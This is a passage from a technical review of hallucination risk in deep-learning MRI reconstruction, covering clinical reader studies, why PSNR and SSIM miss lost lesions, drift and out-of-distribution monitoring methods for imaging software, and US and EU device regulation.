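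Kim and colleagues also used the test set to train a warning method that needs no reference. Their network takes a reconstructed image and its measurements and predicts whether the image contains a hallucination. The AUROC was 91% for artificial details that contradicted the measurements, 77% for artificial details consistent with the measurements, and 73% for the real outputs.

The result on real outputs is encouraging because the network had trained only on artificial hallucinations. But the task was improving low-quality scans, not reconstructing images from scans that skip k-space lines, and the artificial hallucinations mainly changed structures such as the brain's folds and ventricles. A missing tumour may be harder to detect because the image can look like a healthy brain.

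## Reader studies and clinical series of learned reconstruction

Radiologists have compared learned image reconstruction with conventional scans in real patients, but mostly with software that is not generative in the strict sense. Several of these studies used Deep Resolve, which Siemens Healthineers builds into its MRI scanners. Ruff, Hauser and colleagues (2025), in *Multidisciplinary, Clinical Assessment of Accelerated Deep-Learning MRI Protocols*, describe its main component, Deep Resolve Boost. Like VarNet, which has the same general design, Boost alternates a fixed number of times between adjusting the image to better match the measurements and cleaning it up with a network. Boost returns one image per scan, and it can neither generate new scans nor assign a likelihood.

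The clinical evidence applies to generative models only by analogy. The tested software and generative models both use a learned prior to fill gaps in the measurements, so both can hallucinate. Deep Resolve Boost was trained on more than 25,000 image slices from volunteers, so its training data probably lacked many diseases. But its error rates may not apply to a diffusion model, which produces images by random sampling.

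### Radiologists' rankings in the fastMRI challenge

In the 2020 fastMRI challenge, research groups competed to reconstruct brain images from undersampled measurements, and six radiologists ranked the entries by how well they showed disease. Mai reports the radiologists' agreement as Kendall's W, which is 1 if all readers rank the entries identically. W was 0.457 at an acceleration factor of 4 and 0.386 at a factor of 8. In a "transfer" track, which used scans from scanners absent from the training data, W was 0.781.

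The two lower values represent weaker agreement than they may suggest, because W averages about 0.17 when six readers rank at random. If all m readers ranked the same entries, the average rank correlation between two of them is

(mW − 1)/(m − 1).

With six readers, this gives 0.35 at a factor of 4, 0.26 at a factor of 8 and 0.74 in the transfer track.

The organisers found that the radiologists agreed more when the entries' SSIM scores were further apart. Mai takes this to mean that SSIM separated methods reliably only when their images differed grossly. The leading entries may instead have been about equally good, in which case we would expect low agreement.

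Iagaru and colleagues note that even some of the highest-ranked entries produced hallucinations. As in the earlier experiments, a good SSIM score does not rule out small false details.

Mai describes a study by Radmanesh and colleagues in which neuroradiologists judged 65 of 69 brain scans good enough for possible screening at acceleration factors of up to 14. Full diagnostic quality required slower scans. These judgements are about whether an image looks adequate, so a convincing hallucination would pass. Haller et al. (2025), in *The current status of AI-accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use*, warn that lesions may be invented or disappear at very high acceleration.

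### New artefacts with Deep Resolve Boost

The least favourable clinical results come from a study by Hakim and colleagues in the *American Journal of Neuroradiology*, which Iagaru and colleagues quote. It compared standard scans with accelerated scans made using Deep Resolve Boost. The accelerated scans' image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases and at least as good as the standard scan's in 95.7% of sequences. Yet 84.8% of the accelerated sequences contained new artefacts, often in the brainstem and deep grey matter, and existing artefacts became more pronounced in 27.3%. The hippocampus, brainstem and cerebellum were also less clearly delineated.

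The accelerated images had less noise and looked slightly better overall, but in two patients they showed new artefacts in the temporal lobes that could have been mistaken for disease. Other sequences from the same examinations, including high-resolution three-dimensional images, showed no lesions there. A radiologist who had only the accelerated sequence might have reported an abnormality.

Iagaru and colleagues cite these results as evidence that hallucinations are not rare in MRI, but the 84.8% figure does not fully support that conclusion. It is the share of sequences with any new artefact, and one examination usually includes several sequences. New artefacts also include faults such as banding, which radiologists can usually recognise. The share of patients with an artefact that could change their diagnosis may be much smaller.

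### Software, faster scanning or unfamiliar anatomy

The comparison changed both the software and the speed of the scan, so either could have caused the artefacts. Other clinical studies of Deep Resolve have the same problem. Ruff and colleagues used an acceleration factor of 2 for the conventional scans and 4 for the learned ones. In *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality* (Lyo, Mohan and colleagues, 2025), the average acceleration factor rose from 1.54 to 3.58, while the average number of repeated measurements fell from 1.88 to 1.11. Fewer repetitions leave more noise for the network to remove. The patient may also move between the two scans.

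Researchers can isolate the software's effect by reconstructing the same raw data twice. *Deep Learning-Based Image Quality Enhancement Combining Denoising and Super-Resolution* did this for breast MRI. Deep Resolve reduced noise and made structures look more distinct, although measured contrast hardly changed. The experiment doesn't show whether Deep Resolve also creates artefacts when the scanner collects less data.

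Scanner settings also affect the quality of learned reconstructions. Velling, Brix and colleagues (2025) scanned a cylindrical test object and one volunteer with conventional sequences and with Deep Resolve Boost. Averaging more repeated measurements, which normally reduces noise, did not improve the learned images and sometimes made them worse. To avoid losing signal, the researchers recommend keeping the number of repetitions below the acceleration factor. Artefacts disappeared when the scanner covered a much wider area than the image shows. Siemens Healthineers likewise advises users to choose settings carefully, because noise, denoising and the correction towards the measurements all affect how artefacts look.

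Unfamiliar anatomy is a less likely cause of most of the artefacts that Hakim and colleagues found. The artefacts appeared in about five of every six sequences, often in the same parts of the brain, whereas artefacts caused by rare diseases should have been concentrated in unusual patients. Unfamiliar anatomy could still explain some of them. To find out, researchers would have to use the same settings to compare patients who resemble the training volunteers with patients who don't.

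### Favourable comparisons in neuroradiology

Lyo and colleagues scanned 26 patients both conventionally and with Deep Resolve, which gave 113 pairs of sequences. Only 28 pairs showed the brain, and most of the others showed the spine. The learned sequences took 54 seconds on average, compared with 111 for the conventional ones. Four neuroradiologists viewed each pair side by side without being told which was which. They rated their preference from 1 to 5, where 3 meant no preference and higher values favoured the learned images.

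The average rating was 3.56 for overall preference, 3.33 for diagnostic quality and 3.07 for artefacts. The readers agreed poorly, with intraclass correlations between 0.06 and 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement. Lyo and colleagues interpret this disagreement as a sign that the two kinds of image are functionally equivalent. This is weak evidence, though, because readers would also disagree if the rating scale were too crude to detect a real difference. Mai cites an experiment by Tang and colleagues with artificially degraded images, in which radiologists agreed 70.4% of the time when they ranked images but only 25% when they rated them on a scale.

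In written comments, which were more specific than their ratings, the readers noted bands across the vertebrae, stronger ringing at the edge of the spinal cord and a grainier cord on some learned images. On one type of brain image, grey and white matter were harder to tell apart, which could matter in epilepsy. However, small veins that help to diagnose multiple sclerosis were easier to see. Lyo and colleagues did not count how often these differences occurred. They saw no clear case in which the software had hidden disease, but they had no independent evidence of which lesions each patient had.

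Ruff and colleagues studied 33 patients within 48 hours of brain tumour surgery, when the main question is whether any tumour remains. A neuroradiologist, a neurosurgeon, a neuro-oncologist and a radiation oncologist read the scans. They preferred the images made with learned reconstruction in 91% of readings from the 1.5-tesla scanner and 97% from the 3-tesla scanner. Scans using learned reconstruction were 42% faster at 1.5 tesla and 29% faster at 3 tesla.

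No reader saw remaining tumour only on the conventional images. On the 1.5-tesla scanner, the neurosurgeon saw tumour only on the learned images in four patients, the radiation oncologist in two and the neuro-oncologist in one. The neuroradiologist's findings were the same with both methods. The additional findings could be real tumour that was not visible on the conventional images, or false positives from the learned images. Ruff and colleagues had no reference standard to tell which. For one type of image, the two protocols on this scanner also used different pulse sequences, which could have changed how the tissue looked.

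The average structural similarity (SSIM) between the learned and conventional images was between 0.98 and 1.00 for every type of sequence, even though the same pairs of scans had led some specialists to different conclusions about whether a patient still had a tumour.

### What small samples can exclude

A study that finds no harm in n patients can still miss a harm that is fairly common. If the software erases a lesion in a proportion p of the patients who have one, the chance of seeing no such loss among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

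p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Patients with a lesion that the software could erase | Highest loss rate compatible with no observed losses |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 26 | 11% |
| 33 | 9% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even if all 26 patients in the study by Lyo and colleagues had a small lesion, the software could have erased one in nine of the lesions without the study showing it. The 113 pairs of sequences add little precision because they came from the same 26 patients. If only five patients had a small lesion, the study could not have excluded a loss rate of 45%. These figures also assume that the researchers would notice every loss, which requires a reliable record of the lesions. Studies of this size can detect frequent and obvious failures, but detecting rare ones requires thousands of patients with the relevant disease.

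One small clinical comparison found a possible loss of detail. Mai reports that Lang and colleagues compared a two-minute brain examination, partly reconstructed with machine learning, with a ten-minute standard one in 66 emergency and hospital patients. Two neuroradiologists reached the same main diagnosis with both examinations in 65 cases. In the other, a tiny spot that could have been a recent stroke was harder to see on the fast scan. The spot was smaller than the slice thickness, which was 5 mm on the fast scan and 4 mm on the standard one, so the software may not have caused the difference. One discrepancy in 66 patients is compatible with a true rate as high as 7%.

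When there is no record of which lesions a patient has, a separate scan can provide one. In *Super-Resolution Deep Learning Reconstruction for T2∗-Weighted Images*, Asari, Yasaka and colleagues (2025) looked for microbleeds in 69 patients, using a different MRI sequence as the reference. Detection improved with a version of the software that also sharpens the image. The same group found a similar improvement for brain metastases in 47 patients, in *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases*. But both studies compared one learned method with another, so they don't show whether learned methods lose lesions that a conventional scan would reveal.

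### Visual quality and cancer detection in prostate MRI

van Lohuizen, Roest and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing deep learning reconstruction for faster prostate MRI*, avoided the cost of a large reader study by using a second network as the reader. They collected prostate scans from 1,535 men at three Dutch hospitals and kept 306 for testing. They simulated acceleration factors of 4 and 8 from finished images and trained a U-Net to restore the full scan. A detection network, trained only on full scans, then searched the images for probable cancers that radiologists had outlined.

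The main measure was the area under a curve of sensitivity against false alarms per patient, from 0.1 to 2.5. Dividing that area by 2.4, the width of the range, gives the average sensitivity in the table.

| Images | SSIM | Area | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full scan | 1 | 1.58 | 66% |
| Factor 4, missing lines set to zero | 0.68 | 1.29 | 54% |
| Factor 4, U-Net | 0.78 | 1.33 | 55% |
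| Factor 8, missing lines set to zero | 0.51 | 0.95 | 40% |
| Factor 8, U-Net | 0.67 | 1.12 | 47% |

At a factor of 4, the U-Net clearly improved SSIM but hardly improved detection, and the small gain could have been due to chance. When the researchers classified whole patients instead of lesions, sensitivity stayed at 84% with the U-Net's images, but specificity fell from 75% to 54%, so the detector would wrongly flag 46 of every 100 men without a probable cancer instead of 25. In one example, a slight break in brightness in the restored image led the detector to mark a lesion that it had not marked on the full scan. In another, the detector missed a lesion that it had found on the full scan.

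Performance may have dropped because the U-Net's images had lost evidence of cancer, or because they were unfamiliar to a detector that had seen only full scans. Retraining the detector would have helped to separate these causes, but van Lohuizen and colleagues chose not to, partly because radiologists don't retrain for each new technique either. The researchers also asked a radiologist to compare full and accelerated images for 30 patients, half of them chosen because the detector's output had changed most. Agreement between the radiologist and the detector about which images were inconsistent had a kappa of only 0.2 at a factor of 4 and 0.4 at a factor of 8.

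The available evidence suggests that human readers are less affected. Ursprung, Agrotis and colleagues (2025), in *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands*, reviewed 33 studies. Thirteen examined PI-RADS, a five-point score of how suspicious a prostate scan looks, and most of these found good agreement or no significant difference between learned and conventional images. In one, doctors gave significantly higher scores with learned images, and in another, scores changed in 6% of patients.

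These studies were too small to rule out occasional harm. For T2-weighted imaging, the median test group had 46 participants, and the largest, in the study by van Lohuizen and colleagues, had 306 men. Only one of the 33 studies gave enough detail to calculate an effect on diagnosis, so Ursprung and colleagues could not pool the diagnostic results. They did pool ratings of image quality and found no significant advantage for learned images. The pattern of results also suggested that studies favourable to the software were more likely to be published.

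### How often researchers use readers

Mai's review of 263 studies of brain MRI reconstruction, published between 1995 and 2026, found that researchers rarely check quality scores against radiologists' assessments. Only 18 studies (6.8%) included both a pixel-based score and a reader assessment of the same data. None reported a rank correlation between such a score and radiologists' diagnostic judgements for learned brain reconstruction.

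Generative models were among the methods least often tested with readers. Of 80 studies that used them, 31 mentioned hallucinations or unstable results, but only nine (11.3%) used readers. The share was 10.8% for networks that alternate between a learned step and a correction towards the measurements, as Deep Resolve Boost does, and 25.8% for older methods such as parallel imaging.

Mai hypothesizes that the gap persists because engineers and clinicians have access to different data. Engineers can use public raw measurements, which include few patients with urgent conditions, while clinicians see those patients but rarely get the raw data. Only 13 of the 263 studies both released their code and used readers. Mai divided the journals into engineering and clinical groups after seeing the data.

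### Why PSNR barely registers a missing stroke

The mean squared error of a whole brain scan is a weighted average of the error in the lesion and the error everywhere else. If the lesion fills a fraction f of the brain, and the squared error there is r times the error elsewhere, then erasing it changes PSNR by

|ΔPSNR| = 10 log₁₀(1 + f(r − 1)).

A round infarct (tissue killed by a stroke) of 100 mm³ is about 6 mm across. It fills about 0.007% of a 1.4-litre brain, so f = 0.0000714. Mai sets r at 100, meaning the typical brightness error is ten times as large in the lesion as elsewhere. PSNR then changes by 10 log₁₀(1.00707), or about 0.03 dB. With the same r, an infarct of 500 mm³ would change it by about 0.15 dB and a microbleed of 5 mm³ by less than 0.002 dB.

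The conclusion doesn't depend much on the choice of r. Losing the 100 mm³ infarct would lower PSNR by a full decibel only if the squared error there were about 3,600 times the squared error elsewhere. Calculating PSNR slice by slice helps only if someone checks each slice's value. If the infarct lay entirely in one of 20 equal slices, PSNR would fall by about 0.57 dB in that slice, but the average over all 20 would fall by only 0.03 dB.

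A PSNR score with two decimal places would barely show a change of 0.03 dB, though Mai describes this as below the precision with which researchers usually report PSNR. The change would still be impossible to interpret, because a little extra noise across the whole brain could have the same effect.

### Limits of the review and requirements for better tests

Mai took most of the labels from titles, abstracts and index terms, so the percentages are lower bounds. The review recorded a pixel-based score in only 84 of the 263 studies, which is implausibly few for this field, so the true share with both a score and readers is probably higher than 6.8%. The reviewers confirmed that 57 studies (21.7%) used readers. Even if all 57 also reported a score, most studies would still lack the comparison.

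The reviewers did not measure how consistently they extracted these labels. They also could not obtain 81 reports. Some of these may have been reader studies, because recent papers available only by subscription used readers more often than the others (52.0% versus 15.4%). The review covers how researchers test their methods, so it can't show how often software erases a lesion in practice. The PSNR calculation shows only that such a loss could go unnoticed.

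Mai derives five requirements for tests of safety:

- Researchers should accompany every whole-image score with a measure of a specific region or diagnostic task.
- They should compare a score with radiologists' judgements on the same data before treating it as valid.
- Their evaluation should remain meaningful when there is no clean reference scan, for instance because the patient moved.
- They should report performance on new scanners and sampling patterns as a main result. Mai found that 76 of the 263 studies raised this concern, almost always only in the discussion.
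- They should look for hallucinations in the image itself, and not only check its fit to the measurements.

The Dutch prostate study shows that a diagnostic task can reveal a problem that SSIM misses, although the study used a neural network as its reader. For brain scans, such tests also require suitable patients. A public set of expert labels for fastMRI covers 30 kinds of brain abnormality, but none is a bleed. It includes 113 labels for small infarcts, but these don't distinguish new strokes from old ones. The labelled images also don't include diffusion-weighted MRI, the type doctors use to tell them apart.

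## Monitoring in hospitals and regulatory requirements

Tests before installation cover only the patients and scanners available at the time. A hospital may later replace a scanner, change its protocols or start to see a new disease. It can look for such changes with OOD detection, which tests each scan by itself, and drift detection, which compares a recent batch of scans with an earlier one to see whether the overall mix has changed.

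Checking individual scans and monitoring the whole stream of scans can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a hospital takes 100 scans a day and the out-of-distribution scores of familiar scans have a standard deviation of 1. The daily average then has a standard deviation of 0.1. One scan that scores 10 points too high is an extreme outlier, but it moves the average by just 0.1, which is ordinary day-to-day variation. The stream looks stable even if the software has failed that patient. Conversely, if a model trained on equal numbers of men and women starts to receive scans only from men, the stream has drifted, although each scan may be familiar.

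### Control charts for images

Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control*, used a method from factory quality control to detect unfamiliar images and monitor changes in the data over time. Most of the team works at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Their software extracts features from each image and measures their similarity to the average features of familiar images. It flags an image if its similarity is more than three standard deviations from the average similarity for familiar images.

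For a stream, the software averages each day's scores. It can apply the same three-standard-deviation rule to the averages, or keep a cumulative sum (CUSUM) of small deviations. For a fall in similarity, the sum on day i is

S_i = max(0, S_{i−1} + μ − x_i − k),

where x_i is the day's average, μ is the familiar average and k is an allowance for normal variation. An alarm sounds when S exceeds a limit h. Common settings are half a standard deviation for k and four for h. If the daily average dropped by exactly one standard deviation and stayed there, S would grow by half a standard deviation a day and pass the limit on the ninth day. With bell-curve variation around the same lower average, the three-standard-deviation rule would catch the drop on only about 2% of days, an average wait of more than six weeks.

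Zamzmi and colleagues simulated 60 days with 100 abdominal CT slices a day. Up to 1% of the slices had the wrong orientation in the first month, and 3% to 5% did in the second. CUSUM raised an alarm two days after the change. The simpler chart flagged day 37 and then returned to normal, so staff might have dismissed the flag as a fluke. The comparison may be unfair to the simpler chart because the limits they describe are based on the spread of individual images, which would be much too wide for an average of 100.

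Detection depended more on the features than on the chart. With an autoencoder's features, the software caught 92% of images that were not chest X-rays when chest X-rays were the familiar kind, but only 1.4% of individual CT slices with the wrong orientation. A classifier trained on labelled examples of both orientations caught 98% of the wrong CT slices, but also flagged 15% of the correct ones. On a day with 96 correct slices and four wrong ones, staff would review about 15 false flags and four true ones.

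### Chest X-rays during COVID-19

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied a real, not simulated, change in data using 239,235 chest X-rays taken before and after COVID-19 emerged. The X-rays came from Trillium Health Partners, a hospital system with three sites in Ontario, Canada. A classifier searched the images for 14 kinds of abnormality.

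The researchers compared four ways to notice drift. The first tracked the classifier's AUROC, which requires correct labels. The second monitored an autoencoder's features, the third monitored the classifier's outputs, and the fourth combined the last two. To compare an old set of images x with a new set y, they used the maximum mean discrepancy, whose square is

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

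where k measures the similarity of two images' features or outputs. The value is large when images resemble others from their own set more than they resemble images from the other set. A statistical test then gives the probability of such a large value if nothing had changed.

The classifier's AUROC stayed almost flat through the first wave of COVID-19, while the combined method detected both the arrival of COVID-19 cases and the end of the wave, although with a delay. The AUROC could miss an important change because it covered only the 14 abnormalities that the classifier was built to find, so it couldn't show that the classifier lacked a category for a new disease. Detecting drift doesn't show that the drift harmed anyone, however, and Kore and colleagues recommend using a drift alarm as a reason to re-evaluate the model.

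Sensitivity depended on which patients became more common. The combined method detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. The researchers could not explain the difference. The method also needed many images. With 500 images per set, it never detected an increase in the share of men, and with 4,000 it did so only when the increase reached 40%. A department that takes 100 chest X-rays a day would need 40 days to collect 4,000, and a small hospital would need months.

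When the researchers changed the mix of hospital sites, overall performance scores moved by less than 3%, but scores for individual diseases were more likely to change. A model could therefore get worse at finding one disease with little effect on its overall score.

Kore and colleagues treated a p-value below 0.05 as drift and did not correct for repeated testing. A hospital that ran the test every day would get about 18 false alarms a year even if its data had not changed.

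### A generative model as one signal among several

Neither study used a generative model in the strict sense, since a plain autoencoder can't produce new scans or assign a likelihood. *CheXstray* (Soin, Merkow and colleagues, 2022) did use one, a VAE. The software monitors the distribution of the codes that the VAE assigns to chest X-rays, and calculates neither a likelihood nor a reconstruction error. The researchers rejected reconstruction error because a single number contains less information about an image than the full code does.

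The system combines the codes with two other kinds of evidence: the information stored with the image, such as the patient's age and the scanner's manufacturer, and the outputs of the diagnostic classifier. Each day, it compares the previous 30 days with a reference period. Statistical tests give a difference m_i for each item, and the software combines them as

Σ α_i (m_i − ζ_i)/η_i,

where ζ_i and η_i are the item's normal average and standard deviation. The weight α_i reflects how closely the item followed the classifier's performance on earlier, labelled data. The system therefore needs labels once, to set the weights, but not during routine use.

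Soin and colleagues replayed 11,509 X-rays taken at a Spanish hospital in 2014 in their original order, and changed the stream in three ways:

- They replaced all scans after 1 June with ones that the classifier found difficult.
- They added side views, which the classifier had not been trained on, and later removed the front views.
- They mixed in children's X-rays that had no accompanying information, so the system had to rely more on the VAE.

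The researchers report that the combined measure broadly followed the classifier's actual performance. The first experiment is a favourable test because they had also used difficult scans to set the weights. They showed an unweighted version for comparison.

The 30-day window makes CheXstray steadier but slower to react, because one day after a sudden change only about a thirtieth of the window is new. At this hospital's pace, the window holds roughly 950 scans. CheXstray compares the codes with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, and one scan can change the gap that the test measures by only about 0.001, so the system could not warn about an individual patient.

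The studies differ in how close they came to real use.

| Study | Scans | Source of image features | Change to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zamzmi and colleagues | Public CT slices and X-rays, arranged into a 60-day stream | Autoencoder or classifier | Simulated |
| Kore and colleagues | Archive of a three-site hospital system | Autoencoder | Real (COVID-19) and simulated |
| Soin and colleagues | Archive of one Spanish hospital, replayed by date | VAE (generative) | Simulated |

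None of the three archive studies ran on live patients, so none measured what staff did after an alarm. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful* describes a study that used an ensemble of monitors to assess a brain-bleed detector in real time. It also raises the question of what a hospital should do when its monitors disagree, which the archive studies leave open. A change in the images may not affect the diagnosis, and one that does may not harm patients.

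### After a scan is flagged

The best response depends on why the scan is unfamiliar. If the patient moved, repeating the scan may solve the problem. If the patient has a disease that was missing from the training data, repeating the same accelerated scan would skip the same k-space lines, and the same prior could fill the gaps with the same false image. Staff would do better to extend the scan and collect the skipped lines, which shrinks the null space. This is easiest while the patient is still in the scanner, so the warning has to arrive within minutes, and a method that needs 100 diffusion images might be too slow.

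If the hospital has kept the measurements, it can run a conventional reconstruction on them after the patient has left. This removes false details that the learned prior added, but it can't recover a lesion whose signal fell entirely in the skipped lines. It also works much better at acceleration factors of 2 to 4, where parallel imaging is routine, than at 8, where the conventional image may be too noisy or aliased to be useful.

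The remaining option is to give a radiologist both images and the warning. Other sequences from the same examination can help the radiologist, as they did for the two patients whose accelerated scans showed false abnormalities in the temporal lobes. When the flag concerns diagnostic software instead of image reconstruction, the hospital can have the radiologist read the scan without the software's result.

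Repeating flagged scans need not cancel the time saved by acceleration. In the study by Lyo and colleagues, accelerated sequences took 54 seconds on average and conventional ones took 111. If staff repeated every flagged sequence conventionally, the average time would be 54 + 111f seconds, where f is the share flagged. At 10% this is 65 seconds, and acceleration would still save time until about half of all sequences were flagged. The calculation leaves out the time to compute the warning and the work of deciding what to do. The larger problem may be that staff begin to dismiss flags once they learn that most are false, as is the case when unfamiliar scans are rare.

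Without a detector, clinicians would have to notice plausible false images themselves, and the evidence that they can is indirect and discouraging. In the experiment with reconstructed faces, readers identified the better image far more often when they could see the true picture. Two experts who marked hallucinations in brain images agreed poorly with each other. In its draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA also warns that users may be less likely to notice a change in performance when a device is part of a highly automated process. A study that hid known reconstruction errors among routine scans would provide more direct evidence.

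### United States: binding rules and draft guidance

US law already imposes general duties on the makers of medical devices. These rules are binding and apply whether or not a device uses AI:

- The labelling must include adequate directions for safe use for the intended purpose (21 CFR Part 801).
- Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA (Part 803), as well as certain corrections and removals of devices (Part 806).
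- They must run a quality system that covers design, risks and corrective action (Part 820). Since February 2026, this part has relied mainly on the international standard ISO 13485.

The FDA's non-binding draft guidance of January 2025 explains how these duties could apply to AI. It recommends that labelling list compatible scanners and acceptable scan protocols, describe the training data, and give performance figures for important subgroups of patients. Labelling should also describe all known limitations, such as a training set with only a few patients who had a rare form of a disease.

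Such a label describes the scans the manufacturer intended the software for, but it doesn't stop the software from processing others. Some of those other scans are easy to catch without a generative model. If software is authorised only for adults, checking the patient's recorded age will usually work better than an image score, but no similar check exists for a disease that nobody has diagnosed yet.

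The draft recommends testing how well a model performs under reasonably foreseeable changes in its inputs, where the risk justifies it. It suggests that test data from at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. It also says manufacturers should generally have a plan for monitoring the device's performance and changes in its inputs after sale.

Whether the FDA sees that plan beforehand depends on how the device reaches the market. Under the 510(k) route, a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA generally doesn't require a monitoring plan in such an application unless one is already a "special control", a binding condition for that type of device. Under the De Novo route, which is for new types of device, the FDA may create such a condition.

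The FDA has not settled its approach. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the agency asked on 30 September 2025 for comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including what should trigger a reassessment. It also wanted strategies for detecting changes in both inputs and outputs, as reported in RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*.

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October (FDA, 2026). The paper covers monitoring after sale, but the agency states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy. The law firm Katten reports that the paper's approach would match regulatory expectations to a device's clinical significance and degree of autonomy. Manufacturers might also have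 to monitor any general-purpose model that their own model is built on.

Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA aims to finalise the 2025 draft and to write draft guidance on generative AI by the end of September 2027. According to MedTech Dive, no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. If so, hospitals do not yet have experience with regulated generative image reconstruction, and the guidance may arrive before many products do.

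### European Union: device law now, AI law from 2028

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (2017/745) covers software with a medical purpose. Manufacturers must state the intended purpose, warn users about limitations and remaining risks, and collect data on the device's performance after sale. They must also report serious incidents, as well as any significant rise in less serious ones that could affect the balance of benefit and risk.

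The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, but these do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, such as software for screening job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The later date applies to medical devices whose AI counts as high-risk, meaning those that need an independent assessment under the device regulation.

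From then on, manufacturers will have to design such systems so that the people overseeing them can detect anomalies and unexpected performance. Hospitals will have to monitor how the systems work and, as far as they control the input data, make sure it suits the systems' intended purpose. A detector for unfamiliar scans could help with all three duties.

None of the US or EU provisions described here specifically requires an out-of-distribution detector. A manufacturer could try to meet them with clear labelling, checks on patient age and scan type, and regular performance reviews. These measures would do little for a patient who meets every condition on the label but has a disease that was absent from the model's training data.

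### What incident reports can reveal

Incident reports depend on someone noticing that the device was at fault. Suppose a model erases a 6 mm tumour, and another scan six months later shows one of 12 mm. The doctors would probably conclude that the tumour had grown, or that it was too small to see at first. To find the error, someone would have to reconstruct the first image again from the original measurements with a different method, which is impossible if the hospital has deleted them. An invented lesion is more likely to be discovered, because a follow-up scan or a biopsy may contradict it.

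Reports also don't include the number of scans that went well. Ten reported failures among 10,000 scans would be a much higher rate than ten among 10 million. A log of flagged scans would help, but it would omit the unfamiliar scans that the detector missed.

A hospital could avoid these problems with a planned audit. It would collect full measurements from a random sample of patients, delete some of the measurements in software, and compare the image reconstructed from the rest with the image from the full set. Like the clinical comparisons, the audit would need hundreds of patients with lesions to rule out the occasional loss of a lesion, and it would provide little evidence about diseases too rare to appear in the sample.
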